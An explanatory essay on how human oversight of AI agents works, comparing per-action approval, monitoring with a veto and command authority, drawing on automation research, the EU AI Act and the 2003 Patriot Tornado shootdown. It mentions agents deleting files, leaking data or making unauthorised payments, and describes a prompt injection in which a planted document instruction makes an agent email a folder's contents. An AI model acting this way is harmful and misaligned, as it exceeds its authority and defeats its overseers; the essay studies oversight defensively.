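# What human oversight of AI agents can catch: approving actions, monitoring with a veto, and command authority

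## Approving, monitoring and commanding: three places for the human

Human oversight of AI agents means keeping a person in a position to notice when an agent has gone wrong and to stop it. An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions on its own. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The model reads the task, picks a step (search a folder, run a command, send a message), takes in the result and picks the next step. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, describe this as a shift from systems that answer to systems that act. The shift matters for oversight because a person can ignore a bad answer, but a bad command may already have changed something by the time anyone reads about it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, collect examples of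 agents that silently edit or delete files, leak sensitive information, or make payments nobody authorised.

The usual remedy is a "human in the loop". Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase to fields that meant different things by it. In aviation the human was there to prevent unintended harm, in autonomous weapons to authorise consequential actions, and in machine learning to supply feedback for further training. People now use one phrase for all of these jobs, which is a problem, because a person doing one of them can catch failures that a person doing another cannot. (Catching a failure means noticing it and stopping it before its harm is complete. Reading about it the next day usually doesn't count.)

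### One task, three arrangements

Suppose someone tells an agent to clean up the old files on a work laptop. The agent lists the folders, opens some documents to find out what they are, and plans about two hundred changes, mostly deletions.

Under per-action approval, which people call "in the loop", the agent stops before each change, such as deleting a draft, and shows it to a person. It makes the change only if the person accepts. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) define a human as in the loop when the process cannot produce its output without that human's contribution. They call the human's act a gate, and a mandatory sign-off remains a gate however routine it has become.

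Few designers would require approval for every action. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it for deleting files, sending emails and making purchases, but generally not for reading files or searching the web. It also takes into account an action's cost, its effect on other people, and whether the agent has done anything similar before. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes software that pauses only the steps that depend on a pending decision, so an agent waiting for an answer about an old contract could keep sorting photographs.

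Monitoring with a veto, or "on the loop" oversight, reverses the default, so the agent works through the two hundred changes unless the person stops it. The person watches a running list and can block a change or interrupt the agent. If the person goes to lunch, the deletions continue. Baum and Laux's term for the human in this position is a switch, meaning someone who can redirect the process but isn't needed for it to run.

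Under command authority, the person sets a goal, some limits and some standing instructions, such as to work only in Downloads and Drafts, leave anything from the last two years alone, and ask before touching a folder with more than 500 files. The person then does something else; they can order a halt at any moment, but they do not follow the individual changes. Baum and colleagues call the rule-setting part of this anticipatory oversight. They describe a cycle in which the person writes the rules, the agent works, and the person inspects the logs and revises the rules. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. Approving every reply would defeat the purpose of having the agent, and reviewing overall patterns would be too coarse to protect, say, a particular correspondent's confidence. So the written rules include conditions under which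 the agent must stop and hand the matter back.

That scheme draws on an older account by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided a supervisor's work into planning the task, teaching it to the computer, monitoring, intervening, and learning from the result. Command authority moves most of the effort into planning, teaching and learning. Managers delegate to employees in much the same way, but Baum and colleagues point out that an employee has spent years picking up how the organisation works and can answer when the manager asks whether they see why something matters. Nobody can count on either with an agent, so the written limits have to cover more situations, and someone has to think of the awkward cases beforehand. A limit written in the instructions also depends on the agent following it, while one enforced by the laptop's operating system, such as denying the agent access to every folder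 but two, does not.

One person can hold several of these positions at once. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car whose driver must confirm each lane change (a gate) and can override the car's choice of route (a switch). The driver has no time to intervene in emergency braking, but may have adjusted its sensitivity beforehand.

### The ten-level scale

Engineers were grading such arrangements long before there were language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remote-controlled undersea vehicles and their manipulator arms. Fully autonomous machines were out of reach for that work, so the practical options lay somewhere between a human at the controls and a computer left alone, and the two engineers set out ten levels to describe them. The wording most people cite comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens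 (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. In paraphrase, with the file task alongside:

| Level | What the computer does | On the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the human decides and acts | The person deletes files by hand |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The agent lists every file and what could happen to it |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The agent shortlists twenty candidates |
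| 4 | Suggests one option | The agent recommends deleting one file; the person does it |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the human approves | The agent deletes the file after a "yes" |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The agent deletes the file in 15 seconds unless the person cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | The agent deletes the file and reports it |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked | The agent keeps a log that the person can request |
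| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to | The agent reports what it rates as worth reporting |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human | The agent cleans up as it sees fit |

Per-action approval is level 5, a limited time to veto is level 6, and acting first and informing the human afterwards is level 7. Baum and Laux argue that the step from 5 to 6 differs in kind from the others, although the scale presents it as just another step. If the human isn't paying attention, the action is blocked at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

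"On the loop" is less precise than the scale because people use it for two different powers. One is the power to veto an action before it runs, which is level 6. The other is the power to interrupt an agent that is already at work, which has no level on the scale. Someone watching an agent delete files sees each deletion only after it has happened, as at level 7. Pressing stop after the sixtieth deletion saves the files still in the queue but doesn't restore the first sixty.

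Baum and Laux count oversight as real-time if the human can step in before an output takes effect. A batch of decisions that waits overnight for review still qualifies, with a delay. Someone who reads yesterday's log is not overseeing in real time, because they can change only what the system does later. Baum and Laux concede that the label depends on what one counts as the process. This matters a lot for agents, because "the decision" might be a single deletion or the whole clean-up.

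Parasuraman and colleagues also thought a single number was not enough. In their 2000 paper, they separated four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. The file agent might do the first two entirely alone and stop at level 5 for the deletion. The person asked to approve "delete 40 files unused since 2023" then has full control over whether the deletion happens, but relies on the agent to know which files exist and whether anyone has used them. If the agent misread the dates, the person would be basing their approval on that error.

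The main objection to the scale is that a single line from human control to machine control hides who depends on whom. The machine may need the human's permission, the human may need the machine's information, and either dependence can grow without the other shrinking. At level 6, for example, the agent can act without the person, yet the safety of the files depends on that person being awake and at the screen. Baum and Laux describe a subtler case, in which a hospital clinician who has worked for a long time with an early-warning system comes to perceive risk the way the system does. The clinician keeps the full power to override the system but loses some of the independent judgement that the override is meant to apply.

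Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, criticizes the single scale from a designer's point of view. The scale implies that more automation must mean less human control. Shneiderman thinks this is false, because a surgical robot automates a great deal and gives the surgeon finer control over the incision. He proposes two axes instead, one for automation and one for control, with a region for airbags and anti-lock brakes, where no human could act in time and safety has to come from design and testing. He also cites a 2012 report by the US Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, which called levels of autonomy "unproductive" as a basis for planning development. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published descriptions more seriously than expected. These are reasons not to use the scale to measure how much control someone has, but it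 is still useful for marking the boundary between level 5 and level 6.

### From weapons policy to the EU AI Act

The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" became common through arguments about weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, sorted robotic weapons into three groups. In-the-loop weapons select targets and use force only on a human command. On-the-loop weapons do so under an operator who can override them, and out-of-the-loop weapons do so with no human input. A US Department of Defense directive from the same year used the term "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" for the middle group, as Human Rights Watch (2013) noted in a review of the policy. The organisation classes an on-the-loop weapon as out-of-the-loop if supervision is so limited that it makes no practical difference.

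Its evidence included the C-RAM, a US gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An Army publication described a human operator who certifies the target, which sounds like approval. The robotics writer P. W. Singer wrote that the same operator had only a veto, half a second to use it, and little inclination to contradict the machine. Israel's Iron Dome interceptor, by contrast, recommended a response and waited for an operator's command to fire. Operators of both systems had almost no time to act. If they were too slow, the C-RAM fired anyway, whereas Iron Dome held its fire and the rocket got through. Making an action wait for approval is therefore safe only where the delay itself does no harm.

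European policy adopted this vocabulary and changed it. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by advisers to the European Commission, named human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command as ways to achieve oversight. "In the loop" means that a human can intervene in every decision cycle, which the group thought was often neither possible nor desirable. "On the loop" covers human intervention during design as well as monitoring during operation, so it is broader than the weapons term. "In command" means overseeing the system's activity as a whole, including its social and legal effects, and deciding when and how to use it, or whether to use it at all. Command authority over an agent is a related idea, but narrower and more operational. DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026), an article on US military AI, argues for dropping the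 loop metaphor altogether because it suited simple, linear systems but is no longer useful for complex ones.

The binding text is Article 14 of the EU AI Act, and it does not use the loop terms. It covers high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes uses in employment, education and border control; a private clean-up of a laptop would ordinarily fall outside it. Such a system must allow people to oversee it effectively while it is in use. As the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out, the people assigned to oversight must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

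- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
- intervene, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar.

Most of this describes a monitor with a veto. The article requires approval only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it (with exceptions for some police and border uses). Baum and Laux read the article as requiring real capacity to intervene. They think this can protect people better than a rule that merely requires a human to be involved, which someone could satisfy by clicking "approve"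 without thinking. The article sets no time limit within which a stop must work. It requires oversight to match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, and leaves those who build and use the system to work out how quickly a stop must work.

The duty does not bind anyone yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems inside regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

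### What can go wrong

Agents fail in ways that look quite different to the person overseeing them, and the clean-up can produce all the main ones.

The simplest kind of failure is a single-action failure, which a person can recognise from one proposed action. For example, an agent proposes to delete the live database that handles a company's customer orders because its files are in a folder called "old_server". Anyone who reads the approval prompt and knows what the folder contains will refuse.

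A cross-step failure arises from several steps that are each acceptable on their own. The agent moves last year's backups into an archive folder, which is sensible. Forty steps later it empties the archive folder to free up space, which is also sensible if the archive holds only junk. The backups are gone, and no single prompt looked wrong. Baum and colleagues call such failures trajectory-level because they emerge only across many actions.

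An agent that misreads its goal does competent work on something the person did not ask for. For example, a person asks an agent to clear out "old files", meaning superseded drafts, but the agent takes this to mean anything unopened for a year and deletes signed contracts. To someone reviewing the deletions one at a time, each may look like a normal part of a clean-up.

A silent defect is an error in finished work that looks right and passes the visible checks. For example, an agent merges two copies of a budget spreadsheet and keeps the older figures, so the numbers for March are wrong. The file still opens, it has the right name, and the folder is tidy. Mitchell and colleagues warn that reviewing outputs does not reliably reveal such errors.

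In a prompt injection, an outsider causes the agent's action by planting an instruction in something it reads. For example, a document might contain an instruction for any AI system to email the folder's contents to a certain address. An agent that opened the document only to check its age follows the instruction as though its user had written it. The email may be the first thing the overseer can see.

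These categories overlap. A prompt injection can lead to one glaring action or to a series of actions that each look harmless, and the series is harder to detect.

### The timing condition

A monitor's success depends on two lengths of time. The harm window, W, runs from the first visible sign of a failure to harm that nobody can undo. The response time, R, is what the person needs to notice the sign, judge it and make the stop take effect. The monitor catches the failure only if

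R < W.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) also lists having time to act before the consequences unfold as one of the conditions for effective supervision. It warns that greater autonomy can shorten that time while giving each supervisor more to watch.

Under per-action approval, an action does not run until the reviewer approves it, so catching a harmful one depends on recognising the danger from what is on the screen, not on speed. Even a careful reviewer would miss the danger in the archive example, and a tired one does worse, because people scrutinise prompts less as they answer many that are nearly all harmless (approval fatigue). A monitor must also recognise the danger, and must then act quickly enough to stop the action.

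Suppose an agent makes one change every 2 seconds, and the person monitoring it takes 10 seconds to stop it: 3 to notice a problem, 5 to judge it and 2 for the stop to reach the agent. After a wrong deletion appears on the screen, the number of further changes that get through is roughly the response time divided by the interval between actions, here 10/2 = 5. If the person is running ten such agents and needs to stop them all, about fifty get through. These numbers are illustrative, and measured human response times vary widely with the task.

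Suppose first that the agent deletes files permanently and no backup exists. Six files are lost, including the one whose deletion raised the alarm. Stopping the agent saved everything still in the queue, which may be most of the laptop. It couldn't save the first file, because the loss of that file was the first visible sign of trouble, so its harm window was zero. A reviewer who recognised the mistake at the first prompt would have saved all six.

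If the agent instead moves files to a trash folder that keeps them for thirty days, the same five extra actions run, but they hardly matter because the person can drag all six files back. The harm window grows from nothing to thirty days, so even someone who skims the log the next morning is in time. The person with command authority achieved this by changing one standing instruction from "delete" to "move to trash". Without reacting any faster, a monitor can now easily protect a job that they could not fully protect before.

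A veto period delays an action to give the monitor time to stop it. If the agent announces each permanent deletion 5 seconds ahead and the monitor needs 10 seconds to respond, the monitor can't stop the deletion in time. With 15 seconds' notice, the monitor can, as long as they are watching.

Approving every action is slow. At 10 seconds a prompt, two hundred changes take over half an hour of somebody's full attention, while the agent left alone finishes in under seven minutes. For longer jobs, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls it impossible for humans to approve each action. It recommends checkpoints matched to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, with monitoring in between and looser approval rules for agents that have proved reliable. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) similarly suggests that a step that only reads something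 may need no interruption, while a step that changes something may need confirmation before it runs. If the agent asks only after an irreversible step, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls this "notification rather than control". Emergency stops and rollbacks can't replace approval beforehand, because they may fail against agents that act quickly and irreversibly, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cautions.

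The two arrangements have different limits, so they need different tests. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes testing approval by mixing materially wrong proposals in with ordinary ones and checking whether reviewers notice, with the test actions blocked from taking effect. Where the human takes over from a running agent, it would measure the time to acknowledge the alert, the time to competent control, and the number of actions the agent takes during the delay, which was five deletions in the example.

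Whether an action can be undone is therefore a reasonable test for whether it should wait for approval, but the answer isn't always clear from the action alone. Moving the backups into the archive folder was reversible until the agent emptied the folder forty steps later. A rule that classified the move by itself would have let it through without a prompt, and the reviewer who later saw the request to empty the archive would have had to remember or look up what had been moved there.

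## Drone operators who approve each action or veto it

Engineers and psychologists compared approval with veto in the laboratory long before anyone had to supervise a language model. They called approving each action "management by consent" and monitoring with a veto "management by exception". Much of the work involved drones. Air forces wanted one operator to run several at once, but one person can't fly several aircraft by hand, so software would have to make many of the decisions and the operator would have to check them.

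### One operator and up to four drones

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper made the most direct comparison in 2002. Twelve people used a decision aid while supervising simulated drones on a mission to find targets. Under manual control, the operator made the decisions. Under consent, the aid proposed an action and waited for the operator to accept it. Under exception, the aid went ahead unless the operator objected. The participants worked with one, two and four drones. The aid was always right for some participants, but for the others the experimenters planted errors so that it was right 95% of the time. None of the participants knew beforehand which kind of aid they had.

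Consent had clear performance advantages over both alternatives, even though operators handling four aircraft had to spend some time approving every action. A plausible explanation is that having to accept each proposal made operators look at it, but they didn't have to come up with it themselves.

The operators' ratings of their own workload, awareness and trust produced no such ranking. The effect of the arrangement depended on other conditions, such as how many drones each operator had. Self-rated awareness is also a weak measure, since people can't lower their rating for something they don't know they missed.

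*Development of Principles for Multimodal Displays in Army Human-Robot Operations*, a review for the US Army Research Laboratory by Coovert, Prewett and colleagues (2010), breaks the results down by how many drones each person ran. People with one drone made the fewest mistakes in rejecting the aid's errors, people with two had the best targeting accuracy, and people with four reported the highest workload. Choosing the number of drones by targeting accuracy alone would have given each operator two, although operators checked the aid better with one.

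The same trade-off appears in the 18 experiments on controlling several robots that Coovert and colleagues collected. With more robots, people generally got more done but made more errors. In one of those experiments, by Crandall and Cummings, operators with six or eight ground robots had the most successes with targets, but operators with two or four lost the fewest robots. Chadwick found that people took slightly longer to correct a robot's navigation error with two robots than with one, and much longer with four than with two. For a monitor with a veto, that slowdown lengthens the response time R, so a person watching four robots may be too late to stop a failure they could have stopped while watching two.

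The evidence for the advantage of consent comes from only twelve people in one simulation. When Ruff and colleagues ran a follow-up in 2004 with two or four drones, the reliability of the automation had more effect than its level. Coovert and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their wider set of studies. The kind of unreliability matters too, because Levinthal and Wickens found that false alarms hurt operators' performance more than missed alarms did. Someone choosing between approval and a veto should probably ask first how often the machine is wrong, and then whether its warnings can be trusted.

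### Pilots who agreed to things they had not noticed

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested what pilots notice when automation proposes actions for their consent. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents while responding to clearances, which are instructions from air traffic control. The cockpit automation proposed goals and actions, which the pilot could disallow. Every descent contained a conflict that the pilot should have caught.

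In some descents, the conflict came from the clearance itself, which contained incompatible goals. A made-up example is an instruction to slow down and also reach a much lower altitude by a nearby point, when the aircraft cannot lose speed and height that quickly together. In the others, the clearance was fine, but the automation carried it out inappropriately. Suppose the crew enters a new runway, and the flight computer loads the new approach but drops an altitude restriction that still applies.

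The pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure, so they let the proposed actions go ahead. They did worst on conflicts in how the automation carried out a clearance. Among these, they were most likely to miss the ones where the automation did more than they expected.

These pilots flew this type of aircraft for a living and had full power to refuse a proposal. Olson and Sarter attributed the failures to poor feedback from the system combined with the pilots' difficulty predicting what the automation would do next. Both causes are needed to explain the result, because a pilot could spot the dropped altitude restriction either by seeing it on the display or by noticing that the new flight path differed from the one they expected. A proposal that reads "runway 27 left" matches what the pilot asked for, so the pilot has no particular reason to look elsewhere for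 an unwanted side effect.

Requiring approval for an action gives the reviewer time to think only if the rest of the situation can wait too. In a descending aircraft, the automation waits for the pilot's approval, but the aircraft keeps moving toward the ground and the next waypoint, so the pilot still has to answer quickly.

### Out of the loop

Pilots and drone operators check proposals made by other people or by machines. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, described the problem with this in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Designers automate a job because they think the human operator is unreliable, then leave the operator with the tasks they could not automate. That usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge noted that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about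 half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Taking over requires skill, which fades because the operator gets little practice while the machine does the work.

Another of her ironies applies directly to approval. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, or takes more factors into account, the operator has no good way to check those decisions as they come and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

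Researchers call the resulting handicap the out-of-the-loop problem. People who have been supervising automation perform worse when they take over a task than people who were doing it all along. The phrase describes the operator's state of mind, so someone who is formally "in the loop" can be out of it in this sense. Endsley and Kiris tested the problem in 1995 with a navigation task and an expert system, a program that gave advice from stored rules. Their conditions ranged from manual work to full automation, with intermediate levels that included one requiring the person's consent and another giving the person a veto. The expert system then failed, and the participants had to decide for themselves.

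People who had relied on the automation took longer to decide after the failure, and this delay was associated with low situation awareness, or grasp of what was going on. Participants under full automation had taken in the basic facts about as well as anyone else, but they understood less well what those facts meant for the task. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from actively working on the problem to passively receiving answers. People lost less situation awareness when they kept more of the control.

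Wickens, an aviation psychologist, gives a fuller account of the mechanism in Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), *Human-Automation Interaction Research*. One part is complacency, or relying on the automation so much that one stops checking it. The other is the generation effect, which is that people remember actions they came up with themselves better than actions somebody else chose. An operator who has accepted forty proposals therefore remembers less of what recently happened than one who made forty decisions. Similarly, the reviewer who approved the transfer of the backups in the archive example is less likely to remember it than if they had moved the files themselves.

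Kaber, Onal and Endsley (2000) measured the benefits and the drawbacks in the same experiment. Participants operated a simulated remote-controlled robot that handled nuclear material. The experimenters varied how much of the work the computer did and occasionally made the automation fail, so that participants had to find and correct the problem.

During normal operation, the human and robot together performed better with more automation, and participants reported less workload. When the automation failed, people who had been working with a lot of it reacted more slowly, performed substantially worse, and were less aware of certain kinds of problem. People who had been working at the lower intermediate levels of automation, where the human still did a good share of the work, performed best during failures.

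This makes the drawbacks hard to spot in ordinary use. A manager who compared the arrangements during a normal week would choose the most automated one, with good evidence, and would learn about the slow reactions only when the automation failed. Coovert and colleagues cite studies in which people performed worse when automation failed than they would have with no automated help at all.

### Where the costs rise

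Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey pooled 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by "degree of automation", which increases when the machine has more authority or takes over later stages of the work. The four stages, taken from a 2000 paper by Parasuraman and colleagues, run from acquiring information to carrying out the action.

As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved, and workload fell, though less consistently. Situation awareness and performance after a failure got worse. These declines seemed most likely when automation went from helping people analyse information to selecting the action for them.

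Approval and veto are both past that boundary, because the machine has already chosen the action and the person decides only whether it goes ahead. Moving from approval to a veto changes what happens when the person is silent or slow, which can matter enormously. But if Onnasch and colleagues are right, much of the loss of understanding comes earlier, when the person stops working out what to do. A company that requires approval for every action to keep its staff mentally involved may have already given up most of that involvement. An agent that showed what it had found on the laptop and let the person choose which files to delete would preserve more of it, but would take much more of the person's time.

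Some of these drawbacks may be avoidable. A year before the meta-analysis, Wickens argued in Hancock and colleagues' article that the trade-off was "far from inevitable". He cited a 2010 paper in which he and others reported that more automation did not necessarily worsen people's response to failures. He suggested that clear displays might protect operators. For example, operators of a remotely controlled rover kept better awareness when sounds and visual cues indicated what the automation was doing. Training might also help if it explained the automation's logic and taught people to expect surprises. He called these suggestions "hints", which seems an accurate description given the evidence he had.

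### Do students in a laboratory stand in for professionals?

Kaber, who had run the telerobot experiment, later published a position paper that defended research on levels of automation but admitted many of its faults. Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that the faults were fatal. They had spent years running realistic simulator studies of process control, and in their experience the models were little use for predicting how operators would perform.

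Jamieson and Skraaning mainly criticized the evidence behind the 2014 meta-analysis. Only four of its 18 studies used anyone other than students, and one of the four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. They took these four studies and added their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators. They then looked at Kendall's tau, a correlation that runs from −1 (the measure falls steadily as automation increases) to 1 (it rises steadily), with 0 meaning no trend.

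The pattern did not hold. Routine performance rose with automation among airline pilots (tau of 1), fell among the military personnel working outside their expertise (−0.816), and showed no trend in the other three groups. Among the nuclear operators, situation awareness improved as more of their procedures became automated, a large effect in the opposite direction to what the meta-analysis would predict. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that levels of automation may predict how people handle simple tasks that a student can learn in a few hours, but they see little evidence that the predictions extend to complex work.

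According to his critics, Kaber agrees that individual experiments give inconsistent results and that researchers should move from artificial tasks towards the problems that designers of real systems face. He proposes finer-grained models, tested against better data. Until a replacement exists, he thinks designers should not have to give up the levels, which he considers "handy" and the best the field has to offer them. He also points out that the car industry has adopted its own scale for automated driving.

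Jamieson and Skraaning answer that a handy model which predicts badly is a poor guide for safety-critical design, and that 65 years is long enough to wait for it to improve. Several airlines wrote policies around a fixed ranking of automation levels, then abandoned it because pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions on and off in combinations that don't form a single order. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, nobody said yes when a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful.

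The critics are persuasive about the scale, but less so about the danger of being out of the loop. Only one of the five studies in their comparison, a study of air traffic controllers, has an entry for how people performed after returning to manual control, where the main harm should appear. It showed no trend, but that means only that the differences were not statistically significant, and a small experiment can easily miss a real difference. The airline pilots' perfect score covers only routine performance. In that experiment, by Sarter and Schroeder, pilots used a decision aid to deal with ice on the aircraft, and when the aid was wrong they did worse than pilots who had no aid. The harm was greater when the aid told them what to do than when it only reported where the ice was, so the boundary that Onnasch and colleagues described appeared here among professionals.

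Olson and Sarter's result also holds despite the criticism, because it doesn't depend on a theory of levels. Thirty airline pilots could refuse proposals, but they often approved ones they should have rejected. The dispute does rule out inferring a catch rate from a system's level, for example by assuming that a system at level 5 would miss some fixed fraction fewer failures than the same system at level 6.

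### What a proposal puts in front of the reviewer

Reviewers can do well when the evidence is on the screen. In *Investigation of Error Rates When Controlling Multiple Uninhabited Combat Aerial Vehicles* (Prabhala and Gallimore, 2004), twelve volunteers supervised three simulated combat drones. Each drone came across six targets in a mission of just under six minutes. An automated aid labelled each target as friend or enemy, and the volunteers also saw the sensor image, in which a trained person could tell the two apart.

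In one condition the aid was right only half the time. The participants identified the target correctly in 86% of cases when the aid was right and in 85% when it was wrong. The second figure works out to 92 of the 108 wrong labels corrected, since each of the twelve participants saw nine mislabelled targets. The rates are so close that the participants seem to have judged the pictures for themselves and paid little attention to the labels.

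The participants had good reason not to rely on the friend-or-enemy labels, which were right only half the time, no better than a coin toss. That is also a reason not to expect 85% elsewhere, since people who have seen an aid fail repeatedly stay suspicious of it. The aid in Ruff, Narayanan and Draper's experiment was wrong at most one time in twenty, and a reviewer who has just approved nineteen good proposals has less reason to study the next. The friend-or-enemy labels also didn't improve accuracy when they were always on. Participants identified about 90% of targets correctly with no aid, and 96% when they could switch the aid on and off. Prabhala and Gallimore suggest that people trusted the always-on aid too much, but this is hard to reconcile with the finding that they were just as accurate when it was wrong.

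The volunteers, with only an hour's training, were in a better position to catch a mistake than the career pilots. They could see the wrong label and the picture that contradicted it on the same screen. The pilots had to compare the proposal with a flight path they held in their heads, and the proposal did not show some of what the automation was about to do.

An AI agent's failures differ in the same way. A request to delete a live customer database is like the mislabelled target, provided that the prompt makes clear what the folder contains. A reviewer who must approve the action has a good chance of catching the mistake, while a monitor with a veto could recognise it too late to stop the deletion. The emptied archive is more like the dropped altitude restriction, because the danger comes from what was put in the folder forty steps earlier. A person who doesn't know about the backups will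 approve the deletion or fail to veto it, and more time with the same prompt is unlikely to help.

Changing the approval prompt might help the reviewer catch the mistake. If the request to empty the archive also listed last year's backups as the only copy, the reviewer would not need to remember that they had been moved there. But someone has to know to include the backups in the prompt, and an agent that understood why they mattered would probably not have proposed deleting them.

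## Monitors with seconds to act: Patriot batteries in 2003 and an Uber test car in 2018

In three well-documented accidents, people supervising automated machines had the power to stop a fatal mistake and did not use it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews operating Patriot air defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. The crews were watching their displays, which showed enemy missiles that weren't there. In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The Uber employee in the driver's seat could have seen her through the windscreen but was looking down at a phone.

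### The Tornado that looked like a missile

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station with a small crew. When the radar picks up an object, a computer classifies it and displays a symbol for the crew. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two ways of firing. In semi-automatic mode, nothing launches until an operator authorises it, which is per-action approval. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator halts it, which is a veto. The crew can also abort a missile in flight. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and warned the Army in 1992 against relying on the automatic mode.

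In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As the aircraft began to descend, a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile. These missiles home in on radar transmissions, so the Patriot crew had reason to think it was aimed at them.

According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew saw a symbol indicating an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. The battery sent out an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. They fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

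The symbol was wrong because the computer's criteria were too broad. They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and a Tornado coming in to land fit them. The reply was missing because the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply. All coalition aircraft also carried a second, unencrypted code, but the battery did not have the codes loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached its headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and had less information about which aircraft were flying where.

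The Tornado's crew also relied on a machine to warn them of its own faults, but some power failures in the IFF produced no warning in the cockpit. The navigator had checked the switches at the right times, and they were set correctly. Crews had a procedure for flying with a failed IFF, but they could follow it only if they knew about the failure.

### Why watching the display did not help

The volunteers in Prabhala and Gallimore's drone simulation caught wrong labels because they could compare each label with a picture. The Patriot crew had no picture of the Tornado, only a radar track with the computer's label, so a more alert crew would still have seen the same wrong label.

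The missing IFF reply was weaker evidence than it seemed, because neither a missile nor an aircraft with a broken transponder answers an IFF signal. The computer had also already used the missing reply as one of its grounds for classifying the track as a missile, so a crew member who took it as confirmation of that classification was counting the same fact twice.

There was also general reason to doubt that a missing IFF reply meant an aircraft was hostile. The Defense Science Board (2005) found that the encrypted IFF system performed "very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises. The board also reported that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles, which is more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile.

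When almost everything in the sky is friendly, even a very accurate system can be wrong in a large share of its alarms. Two mistaken shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is roughly one in 20,000, but Hawley counts eleven engagements in total, so nearly one in five was against a friendly aircraft. The sortie figure is a rough guide, since the radars may have observed each aircraft many times. Even so, a crew that knew the ratio would have had good grounds to doubt a missile symbol.

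The board says the Army instead used a largely automatic protocol and trained its operators to trust the software, an approach that would make sense under a heavy missile attack. The Ministry of Defence adds that training had focused on generic threats, not on those specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms.

The inquiry found that if the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, which might have exposed the mistake. But if the aircraft had been a missile, waiting could have killed the crew. US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that they had fired in perceived self-defence, had followed their rules and had not been negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

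Robert Riggs, a reporter embedded with a Patriot battery, described operators who saw spurious ballistic missiles appear on their displays and wondered whether they were real. His account is in a news report preserved in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures. In an episode quoted by The Register (2004), a representative of Raytheon, the company that makes Patriot, burst through the door shouting "Don't shoot!"

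Someone approving the laptop clean-up would be in the same position if the agent had misread the files' dates. They could check the proposal if they had a list of the files and their dates from the operating system rather than from the agent.

### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any missile was fired. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The computer could still pick a target, but no missile would launch until someone returned a launcher to ready. This in effect added an approval step to a system designed to fire unless an operator vetoed it.

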